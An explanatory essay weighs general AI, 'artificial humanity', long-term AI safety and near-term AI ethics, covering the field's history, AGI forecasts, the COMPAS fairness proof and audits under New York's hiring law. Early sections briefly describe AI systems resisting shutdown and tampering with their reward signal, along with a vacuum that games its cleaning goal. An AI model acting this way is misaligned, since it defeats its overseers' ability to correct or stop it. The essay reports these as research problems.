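# Whether to Pursue General AI and "Artificial Humanity" Alongside Near-Term AI Ethics

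## What is being compared

The debate over priorities in artificial intelligence (AI) is about how researchers, companies, foundations and governments should divide their money and attention. Some researchers want to build machines with general intelligence. Some want machines with a human moral sense or human feeling. Others think the money should go to addressing the harms AI does now, such as invasions of privacy and biased decisions. There are at least four options, though the debate often treats them as two, the present and the future. Someone who favours one of the future-minded options may want another banned.

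### Four activities

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. The most familiar attempt to build it is the work behind ChatGPT, the chatbot of the American company OpenAI. ChatGPT runs on a language model, an AI system that engineers first train on large amounts of text to continue it, and then train to answer questions and carry out tasks. People have pursued this goal of general AI in very different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online guide by the computer scientist Pei Wang (2007, with revisions up to February 2026), lists both ChatGPT and Cyc as representative projects. The Cyc team expected to encode at least a million facts about everyday life in a formal language.

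Artificial humanity means building into a machine the qualities people think of as distinctively human, such as conscience, empathy, selfhood or feeling. No established research field goes by that name. An ordinary nursing robot might detect a fall and call for help, while one with artificial humanity would also worry about its patient. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) argue that nobody knows whether general intelligence requires anything like worry, and that AI researchers have long conflated human intelligence with human psychology. A robot's appearance is a poor guide to whether it is meant to have these qualities. Researchers use iCub, a child-sized robot, to study how skills and motivation develop, but as Dietrich and colleagues point out, nobody intends it to be an artificial child.

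Long-term AI safety is research and governance aimed at preventing catastrophe from more capable future AI. One standard problem is that an AI system might resist being switched off. If a system picks whichever actions best complete its task and is capable enough, it will tend to avoid being switched off, because that would stop it from completing the task. This is true even if nobody programmed it to care about survival. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) calls systems without this tendency "corrigible" and suggests looking for ways to design a system's goals so that it will not resist shutdown or being given a different task. A researcher can work on this problem while hoping that nobody builds general AI for a long time.

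Near-term AI ethics is research and governance aimed at harms from AI systems already in use or soon to be. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, list data privacy, algorithmic bias, self-driving car accidents and autonomous weapons as typical concerns. One example is auditing a medical diagnosis program to see whether it misses a disease more often in women than in men.

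"Long-horizon work" is a convenient term for general AI, artificial humanity and long-term AI safety, but these categories overlap with each other and with near-term ethics. Russell and colleagues list "machine ethics" under short-term priorities because a self-driving car already has to trade a small risk of injuring someone against near-certain damage to property. In their long-term section, they suggest that powerful future systems might acquire values by methods modelled on how humans acquire theirs, which would be a step towards artificial humanity for the sake of safety.

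### Three questions

To ask whether these activities should go ahead together is to ask three things at once:

- Is the activity permissible at all?
- How much support should it get, in money, staff and political attention?
- What should come first, if one activity ought to wait for another?

Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Almost everyone thinks it is permissible to study medieval coins, but almost no one wants a government to spend billions on it. Something can also need to come first without needing the most money. A safety inspection, for example, costs far less than the building but must happen before anyone moves in.

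Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, is an example of how one person's answers can diverge. He helps lead a company that is trying to build general AI, so he presumably thinks the project is permissible. Over a weekend in early September 2026, OpenAI described how its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks over many steps) were speeding up its research. At the same time, Pachocki set out the dangers of that acceleration, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. It is consistent to think that a project is permissible and that it is moving too fast for the precautions around it. Holding both views does not settle what share of a research budget should go to safety, or to the people whom today's systems harm.

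The activities may also differ in whether they are permissible. Dietrich and colleagues think it immoral to build a machine with a humanlike psychology, chiefly because it could suffer. For anyone who accepts their argument, this kind of artificial humanity should never be funded. They have no such objection to AI in general, and would like to see systems that work alongside people and make up for human weaknesses.

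### How the division arose

General AI came first. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought support for a ten-man, two-month study at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems "now reserved for humans" and improve themselves, and they thought a well-chosen group could make a significant advance on at least one of these in a summer. They conceded that computers might lack the necessary speed and memory, but thought the bigger obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the programs. None of their seven topics concerned feeling, conscience or harm. The closest they came to a human quality beyond reasoning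 was creativity, which they suspected might come from adding well-guided randomness to orderly thought.

The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, takes a harsher view of this founding document. She argues that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start, one that grouped unrelated problems, appealed to a funder and distanced the group from cybernetics, a rival field around the mathematician Norbert Wiener. She adds that the proposers avoided having to support their central claim by calling it a conjecture. They offered no argument for it, but untested conjectures are normal in a research proposal. Her complaint applies more strongly to later researchers who treated the conjecture as established.

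Work that was expected to take a summer went on for decades, and funders lost patience. Bender traces the first big cuts in the United States to the 1966 ALPAC report, a review of machine translation, and those in Britain to a 1973 report by the mathematician James Lighthill. According to a later account of the *Lighthill 1973 Report*, he supported research on automation and on computer models of the brain, but attacked the basic work on robotics and language. British confidence in the field stayed low for almost a decade.

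According to Wang, mainstream AI moved from general-purpose systems to special-purpose solutions during the 1970s and 1980s, partly because the original problem had proved so hard. Nilsson (1995), in *Eye on the Prize*, called the results "performance programs", each highly competent within a limited area. Nilsson also predicted a return to general programs that would use the specialised ones as tools, much as people do, which is similar to how AI agents work today. Researchers' ambitions may have changed less than their daily work, since the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) thinks the goal of human-level intelligence drew most of them into the field for its first sixty years.

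The ambition got its current name in the early 2000s. *Who coined the term "AGI"?* recounts how Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book around 2002 under the provisional title "Real AI", which seemed too controversial. Shane Legg, a former employee of Goertzel's, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel later learned that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technologies and their risks. According to the publisher's description of the book, the editors thought this work was distinctive because it aimed to engineer general intelligence "in the short term". About 40 researchers attended a workshop in 2006, and Wang dates the field's own conferences from 2008 and its journal from 2009. Legg later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and after 2012, when neural networks with many layers began to produce striking results, several large companies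 presented their own systems as steps towards general AI.

In January 2015, people who would soon be on opposite sides signed the same open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, had just held a conference in Puerto Rico. The letter is short and mild. Its signatories, who included all three founders of DeepMind, wanted more research on making AI beneficial as well as capable. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, reported that more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed by 11 January. The total number of signatories later passed 11,000. Four days after the CSER notice, Elon Musk, who also signed, announced $10 million for research grants with a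 similar aim, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots.

The accompanying agenda, by Russell and colleagues, has a short-term half, on issues including jobs, legal liability, weapons and privacy, and a long-term half on much more capable systems. Verification, validity, security and control are technical themes in both halves. Validity concerns systems that do what their designers specified and still behave badly. In the short-term example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The long-term example has a similar fault but very different stakes, because the system is capable enough to tamper with the signal that rewards it.

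The short-term half of the agenda has no entry on discrimination by algorithms, an omission that reflects when the agenda was written. Race, class and gender come up only in a passage on automation and income. Researchers working on fairness in machine learning were just starting to organise. They had begun to hold workshops in 2014, and by 2018 they had their own conference. Meanwhile, hospitals and police forces were adopting machine learning, which gave these researchers real systems to examine. By 2020, Prunkl and Whittlestone described a fast-growing field of AI ethics and society, with new initiatives, workshops and research centres every year.

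They also described a feud within it. Some researchers on near-term issues called long-term worries overblown and a distraction, while some on the other side thought the long-term problems were far bigger than any present ones. Oren Etzioni, head of an AI research institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had both signed the 2015 letter. Etzioni later argued against Bostrom's warnings about superhuman AI by citing surveys in which experts did not expect it soon. But Prunkl and Whittlestone note that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. In their view, the two men actually disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the risk now.

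The dispute reached the general public in 2023, when prominent researchers and executives warned of catastrophe from future AI and critics replied that such warnings drew attention away from people whom AI was already harming. That October, however, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice published a joint letter calling for American policies against both current and future harms. By 2025 the institute had moved well beyond the mild language of its first letter and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be built safely and strong public support for building it.

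### What AI can do in December 2026

AI systems can now do a good deal of skilled intellectual work without help, but their performance is uneven. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how much the company's agents speed up AI research. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), it found that the agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours on their own, succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. In *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) dates the change in everyday programming to November 2025, when coding agents began to get most of his daily problems right at the first attempt. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written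 for the independent evaluator METR, found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve. Outside programming and mathematics-like puzzles, the record is more mixed. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own office, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles, to find out whether they could replace its staff. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) answered in October, "not yet". The same newsletter reported that in six months the best models had gone from struggling with a difficult strategy video game to winning more than 90% of runs at its base difficulty.

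## What near-term and long-term mean

People in this debate rarely attach dates to "near-term" and "long-term". A researcher who calls an issue long-term may mean that it will arise decades from now, that it requires machines far more capable than today's, or that its effects would last for centuries. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a government could adopt a crude algorithm this year, and its citizens could live with the results for generations.

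### Presentists and futurists

In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, named the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists claim that attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists claim that it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI in the long term. Baum acknowledges that some experts accept both claims, which do not contradict each other. The two sides conflict only over how to divide limited attention.

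Baum found two very different motives among futurists. Some want to build general AI because they see it as the grand intellectual goal of their field, and they accept that their work may have little practical use for years. Others are motivated by ethics. They believe that future lives count as much as present ones and could be far more numerous, so they look for anything that might change the course of civilisation, such as AI, nuclear war or global warming. Some of them may want to stop the first group from building general AI.

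The presentists are just as mixed. When Baum was writing, most AI researchers belonged to this camp, largely because they thought that claims about distant machines were untestable and that making them could damage their reputations and contribute to another cycle of hype and disappointment. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, argued instead in a 2016 newspaper article that talk of an existential threat distracted people from the sexism and racism that engineers were already building into algorithms.

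Baum's camps therefore group people by which machines they think about, regardless of what they want done about them. An engineer who improves targeted advertising and a campaigner who wants to ban it can both be presentists. Baum recognized this problem and proposed regrouping researchers by whether they care about AI's effects on society.

### Four scales

Prunkl and Whittlestone object to the labels "near-term" and "long-term" because people use them inconsistently, sometimes within a single definition. One of their examples, a 2017 career guide by Miles Brundage, defines near-term issues by date, as those society is dealing with today, but long-term issues mostly by capability, as those that arise only or mainly when AI is much more advanced. *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2019) similarly describes short-term challenges as immediate or imminent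 and longer-term concerns as less certain.

Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the two labels with four scales:

- Capabilities: does the work concern current AI systems or much more advanced ones?
- Impacts: does it concern immediate effects on society or possible effects much further in the future?
- Certainty: does it concern effects that are fairly certain and well understood, or more speculative ones?
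- Extremity: does it concern effects of every size, or give priority to those that may be especially large?

Each scale is a matter of degree. Capabilities and impacts are two ways to understand what "near" and "long" refer to, while certainty and extremity are closer to people's reasons for choosing a topic. The scales are partly linked, since anyone looking for the largest possible effects usually has to accept some speculation.

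Separating the scales reveals combinations that the old labels hide. Prunkl and Whittlestone place several research groups on a chart of capabilities against impacts. The AI Now Institute falls in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. The Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford, works mostly on long-run effects, but of systems at many levels of capability. Prunkl and Whittlestone put most of their own research in a less crowded area, the medium- and long-run effects of AI that exists now or will exist fairly soon, such as how applications that need large amounts of data are changing what people expect to keep private.

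Two people can also be at the same point on the chart for different reasons. One researcher may study current algorithms because advanced AI seems very far off, and another because society owes most to its worst-off members. The first might change topics after hearing of a breakthrough, but the second would have no reason to. The scales are good for describing projects, but they aren't enough to decide which project deserves a grant.

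*Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society* (Baum, 2020) lists six dimensions on which near-term and long-term AI can differ: date, feasibility, certainty, capability, impacts and urgency. Baum defines near-term AI by feasibility, as AI that already exists or has a clear path to being built and deployed, and long-term AI by capability, as AI with at least human-level general intelligence. He admits that these definitions don't match dates neatly. For example, the US Air Force plans to fly the B-52H bomber, which dates from the 1960s, through the 2050s. If engineers installed a current algorithm in the bomber and never replaced that algorithm, the bomber would still be running near-term AI in the 2050s. General AI would count as long-term even if a company finished it next year.

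Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh instead criticise treating the two sets of issues as disconnected, because today's research directions and policies could greatly affect what happens later. That is plausible, but it does not show that the distinction is a bad one. Doctors have good reason to distinguish paediatrics from geriatrics, even though health in childhood affects health in old age.

### Three hard cases

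The table below places three kinds of AI on Prunkl and Whittlestone's scales. None of them is near-term or long-term on every scale.

| Case | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated decisions on welfare benefits | Current, and often simple | Immediate, possibly lasting for generations | High for lost payments, low for lasting inequality | Severe for a household, and large in total if a whole country uses the system |
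| Autonomous weapons | Current for striking a target, more advanced for reliably sparing civilians | Immediate in war, lasting if the weapons become commonplace | Moderate: some use already, little experience of mass use | Deadly now, potentially far worse |
| AI that does AI research | Current for many tasks of a few hours, much more advanced for replacing researchers | Immediate inside AI companies, possibly very long-lasting outside them | High for current use, low for a runaway acceleration | Modest so far, potentially the largest of the three |

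Even automated benefit decisions, which seem the clearest near-term case, could have long-term effects. If a program that flags suspicious claims wrongly stops a family's payments, the harm is immediate and easy to understand. But if the family is evicted and the children have to change schools, some of the damage could outlast the error by decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from current algorithms might have irreversible consequences for inequality. Baum argues, by contrast, that racial bias in criminal sentencing may have little long-term effect compared with a future transformative AI. Researchers could follow families for years after the benefits office corrects its mistake to find out whether the harm fades or accumulates.

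Autonomous weapons, which use AI to select and attack targets, are a standard example of a near-term issue. But Baum argued in 2020 that near-term AI could not adequately tell combatants from civilians, and that medium-term AI might. The weapons whose legality people debate may therefore be more advanced than those militaries can build now. Campaigners say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already seen limited use in conflict zones, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

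On 21 November 2026, countries at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on "killer robots" by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook. *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (The News International, 2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules on a short timetable, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. The conference works by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The final text left open whether new rules would be binding.

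This delay is one way an immediate problem can become a long-term one. Campaigners want limits before the weapons are too common to regulate easily, and each year of talks gives armies more time to buy them. One critic of the Geneva outcome was Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, which Baum associates with the futurists. He objected to weapons that he said were already enabling atrocities.

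AI that does AI research is the hardest of the three to classify as near-term or long-term. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines would improve themselves until they far surpassed human intelligence. Baum treats this as an early statement of the futurist position. Companies can now measure part of this process. In October 2026, OpenAI measured a 46% success rate for its agents on research tasks of two to four hours, double its March estimate of 23%. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. But The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that the mix of tasks changed over the same period, so some of the improvement may have come from staff getting better at choosing what to delegate.

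These figures show that AI research by AI belongs at the "current" end of the capabilities scale for many tasks. They do not show that an intelligence explosion is under way, and how far each improvement will speed up the next remains speculative. OpenAI staff still complained about the agents' research judgment, and when asked about particular ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, a recent model, they credited humans. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights.

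### How forecasts move the boundary

Whether general AI is a distant concern depends on when it will arrive. In the surveys that Baum reviewed in *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, AI researchers gave estimates spanning many decades, and some expected it quite soon. Baum doubted that the respondents, or anyone else, were experts on this question, since earlier predictions about AI had often been unreliable.

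Some recent forecasts predict major AI milestones within a few years, but the milestones differ. The DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis expects general AI, meaning human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. A narrower milestone is the "Superhuman AI Researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expect it to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. An AI could reach this milestone and still be unable to do many other jobs, so someone could agree with the 2027 forecast and still expect general AI to take much longer than Hassabis does. That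 position is harder to hold for anyone who thinks these AI researchers would quickly build AI that can do the other jobs too.

Lifland and colleagues had expected it later, but revised their forecast after METR, the independent evaluator, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This is a serious reason to shorten a forecast, but The Rundown AI notes that METR did not run a controlled experiment and that Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR had found most informative.

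Recent progress also supports shorter AI timelines. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared earlier predictions with 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months. Eighteen months is a short period for testing forecasts that look decades ahead.

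In September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Without one, nobody can check even the claim that general AI exists today.

### What is left of "long-term"

If the short forecasts are right, "long-term" can no longer mean "far away". General AI in 2028 would be close to entering use, so work on its harms would fall within near-term AI ethics as most people define it. A common presentist argument would also lose its force. Etzioni suggested in 2016 that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention, but general AI in 2028 would arrive only 12 years after he wrote.

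Forecasts that advanced AI will arrive soon also weaken the case for dealing with today's problems first and advanced AI afterwards. Prunkl and Whittlestone observe that slow progress would leave time for that order, while fast progress would make preparation much more urgent. Even then, preparation would not necessarily deserve more money than today's problems. Its supporters would also need to answer Ng's objection that nobody can work productively on machines they know so little about, although researchers can now study agents that do some of the work in question.

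The middle of the range would shrink too. Parson, Re and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context*, drew attention to a neglected period in which AI transforms societies while remaining mostly under human control. A piece from Cambridge, *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond 'near-term' and 'long-term'*, recommends studying effects five to 15 years ahead, because a technology's effects are hard to predict early on and hard to change once they are obvious. If general AI is two years away, there may be no such middle period. If it is decades away, the period could be long, and AI that outperforms people in some occupations and fails in others would be normal.

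The differences over impacts, certainty and extremity would remain even if general AI were expected very soon. Two researchers in 2028 might study the same new general AI system, one checking whether it rejects qualified job applicants because of their race, the other asking whether people who come to depend on it could permanently lose the ability to govern themselves. They could still disagree about how much weight to give a large but speculative harm, or people who are not yet born. Baum's ethically motivated futurists would want transformative AI to get attention even if it were centuries away and unlikely, so no forecast of its arrival date would resolve their disagreement with the presentists.

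## What near-term AI ethics does

People who work on near-term AI ethics rely mostly on five methods to find, prevent and correct harms:

- Measuring errors: comparing how often a system is wrong about different groups of people.
- Auditing: examining a system's results, ideally through an outsider with no stake in them.
- Documentation: publishing where the training data came from and how well the model works for different groups.
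- Impact assessment: working out, before a system goes into use, whom it could hurt and whether to use it at all.
- Appeal: giving people a way to learn about a decision and contest it.

### A conflict between fairness measures

Two reasonable ways of comparing a program's errors across groups can lead to opposite conclusions about whether it is fair. The best-known case is COMPAS, which American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that both sides could be right, because when two groups reoffend at different rates, any imperfect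 program that meets Northpointe's standard will have unequal error rates.

The proof needs four quantities:

- The base rate, p, is the share of a group who go on to reoffend.
- Precision, PPV, is the share of people flagged as high-risk who go on to reoffend.
- The miss rate, FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag.
- The false positive rate, FPR, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the program flags anyway.

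In a group of N people, pN will reoffend. The program flags all of these except the ones it misses, which makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

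Suppose precision is 0.8 and the miss rate is 0.3 in both groups, but half of group A reoffend and only a fifth of group B do. A precision of 0.8 means one wrong flag for every four correct ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Reoffend | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged | 700 | 280 |
| Wrongly flagged | 175 | 70 |
| Do not reoffend | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| False positive rate | 17.5% | about 4.4% |

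Among people who will never reoffend, those in group A are four times as likely to get a high-risk rating as those in group B.

A more accurate program would not remove the imbalance. With a precision of 0.95 and a miss rate of 0.1, the false positive rates fall to about 4.7% and 1.2%, which is still a ratio of four to one. As long as precision and miss rates are equal across the groups, that ratio depends only on the base rates, so the false positive rates can be equal only if the program never flags anyone wrongly.

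Engineers could instead adjust the program until group B has the same error rates as group A. It would then wrongly flag 280 (17.5%) of the 1,600 people in group B who do not reoffend, and correctly flag 280 who do. A high-risk rating would be right 80% of the time in group A and 50% of the time in group B, so a judge who treated the two ratings alike would misjudge people in group B.

Whether a false positive or a false negative is worse depends on what the court does with the risk rating. If it keeps high-risk defendants in jail, there is a strong case for equalising false positives, since each one means locking someone up for a crime they were not going to commit. If a high rating brings drug treatment or help finding work, a false negative may be worse, because the person misses out on that help. Engineers can calculate the consequences of each option, but someone still has to decide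 which to accept.

The real gap was smaller than in this example. Among 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, according to the records Chouldechova used. If police arrest members of one group more readily for the same conduct, these base rates partly reflect differences in policing.

### What auditors find

Much of the recent evidence on discrimination by algorithms comes from hiring. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes auditing as a kind of experiment, in which investigators look for discrimination while controlling for other factors that could explain a decision. In the classic version, investigators send employers matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name.

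*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) ran this test on 14 language models. It used about 6,000 real American job adverts and invented pairs of candidates with identical records, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name. Each model judged about 24,000 pairs, deciding only whether to offer each candidate a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, favoured White-named candidates by 2.12 percentage points. For 100,000 Black applicants, that would mean about 2,000 lost interviews. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names, and nine favoured Black names, by up to three points. A single model from 2023 is weak evidence for a trend, and a commercial hiring product may add filters and instructions that this test left out. But the result is a good reason not to assume that a bias in one model will persist in the next.

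To find out what happens to real applicants, researchers need companies' records. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), Bommasani, Bana and colleagues obtained 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from pymetrics, a vendor whose programs score people on how they play online games. They used the impact ratio, one group's selection rate divided by the most-selected group's rate. If 50 of 100 men advance and 40 of 100 women do, the ratio for women is 0.8. American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule.

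Overall, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues analysed each job separately, 10.6% of positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and about a quarter of Black applicants' applications went to those positions. They compare this to a vendor that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, whose totals could still look equal. The records end in 2022 and most applicants did not state their race, so the true figures could differ, and Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted.

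They also found a harm that checking one employer at a time would miss. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, more than chance would predict. A flawed program from a popular vendor can shut someone out of many firms, which a prejudiced recruiter at one firm can't do.

Some exclusion happens before the software runs. In *Applied and Filtered*, Galdón-Clavell (2026) audited Barcelona's public employment agency using about 497,000 records of candidates matched with vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Men and women did equally well overall, but for mid-salary jobs women reached the shortlist at 79% of the men's rate. People aged 55 and over made up 15.6% of the city's labour force, but none appeared in the records. Testing the search software alone would not have revealed this. The agency also could not have explained all of its results, because its staff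 did not record their search keywords and the software vendor did not disclose how its matching worked.

### Documentation, assessment and appeal

Better documentation would help with that last problem, but companies mostly decide for themselves how much to publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores major AI companies on what they disclose, reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, close to the 2023 average of 37. Some of the fall may not reflect reduced disclosure, since the average can also change when the index covers different companies or its criteria become harder to meet. Still, the fall suggests that progress on voluntary disclosure is easy to lose.

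An impact assessment is meant to catch problems before they harm anyone. Galdón-Clavell mentions an Austrian algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three tiers, partly by gender and by whether they had someone to care for. An assessor would ask what happens to people in the lowest tier and whether caring for someone should help put them there. In the Netherlands, a court in The Hague intervened later, ruling in 2020 that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights law. Officials also need to know which systems they have. State auditors found that New York City relied on its agencies to report their own AI tools, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

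Appeals let individuals contest decisions about them, but people whose applications fail usually can't tell whether a program rejected them, let alone why. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) proposes checking decisions one at a time and having a human review the suspicious ones. Deciding what counts as suspicious is difficult. Reviewers get too many sound decisions to check if the threshold is too low, and they miss real harm if it is too high. A threshold tuned on one set of data also worked poorly on another. Even a good appeals process corrects only the cases that people bring, so it can't replace an audit of the whole system.

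### New York City's hiring-audit law

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, passed in 2021, an employer may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but no tool has to pass its audit. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.5 can comply by publishing that number. Publicity was meant to push employers towards fairer tools and let applicants avoid the worst ones.

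Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), tested whether applicants could find employers' audit reports and notices. In late 2023 they had 155 students search as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices.

This does not mean that 95% of employers broke the law, since some may not have used such tools and others may have sent notices only to people who applied. The law also covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for example by giving its score more weight than any other criterion, and employers judge this for themselves. Of the 26 companies that replied to Wright and colleagues, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", so nobody can find out whether the law has reduced discrimination. One company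 said it had stopped using automated tools for its New York jobs because of the law, which is a change in practice but not obviously one towards fairer tools.

By November 2024 there were more audits to study. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting all the audits they could find, 116 in 44 reports. Of these audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. That figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier study's nine of 386 published ratios, because each audit contains many ratios and a single low one puts it among the 53%.

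The audits often relied on poor data. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 if all of these applicants belonged to whichever group was being examined, though they consider that unlikely. If they resembled the applicants whose race and sex were known, the figure was 28%. Some auditors did not use real applicants, and in at least one case a random number generator produced the applicants' scores.

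Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the department responsible.

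The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that its resources were limited, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by Timko and Schmidt, whose firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full, but declined to investigate why there were so few complaints or to set up ways of looking for violations that nobody had complained about. Those refusals are hard to defend, because if most complaints don't reach the department, the number it receives is a poor measure of how many employers are breaking the law.

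This may be changing. The department now has a new commissioner, more money and staff, and a research division, and has made algorithmic decisions a priority, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). Repeating the students' search would be an easy way to see whether employers have responded.

Audits have a better record when the company cannot opt out. In 2018 and 2019, researchers publicly tested named companies' facial analysis software for differences between groups, and *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) credits audits of this kind with changing vendors' behaviour. The researchers chose which companies to test and published their findings, whereas in New York the employer decides whether the law applies and hires the auditor. But public testing is laborious, and researchers usually do it only once.

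### Criticisms and replies

Companies and governments have issued many statements of ethical principles for AI, and critics often complain that nothing happens to anyone who ignores them. The principles can also be too vague to violate. ProPublica and Northpointe could both have signed a pledge to treat defendants fairly and still disagreed about COMPAS. Defenders can reply that principles are a starting point and that some become law, as the demand for outside scrutiny did in New York's Local Law 144. But that law also lacked enforcement in its first two years, even though it carries fines.

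Another criticism is that audits check too little. New York's audits cover race and sex but not age or disability. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The required statistics can also miss obvious bias. For tools that give candidates a score, auditors compare the share of each group above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, who worked for the auditing company Holistic AI, argued in *Local Law 144* (2023) that this cannot reliably detect bias. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. The audit would miss the discrimination if the employer then interviewed only the top 20 scorers and all of them were men.

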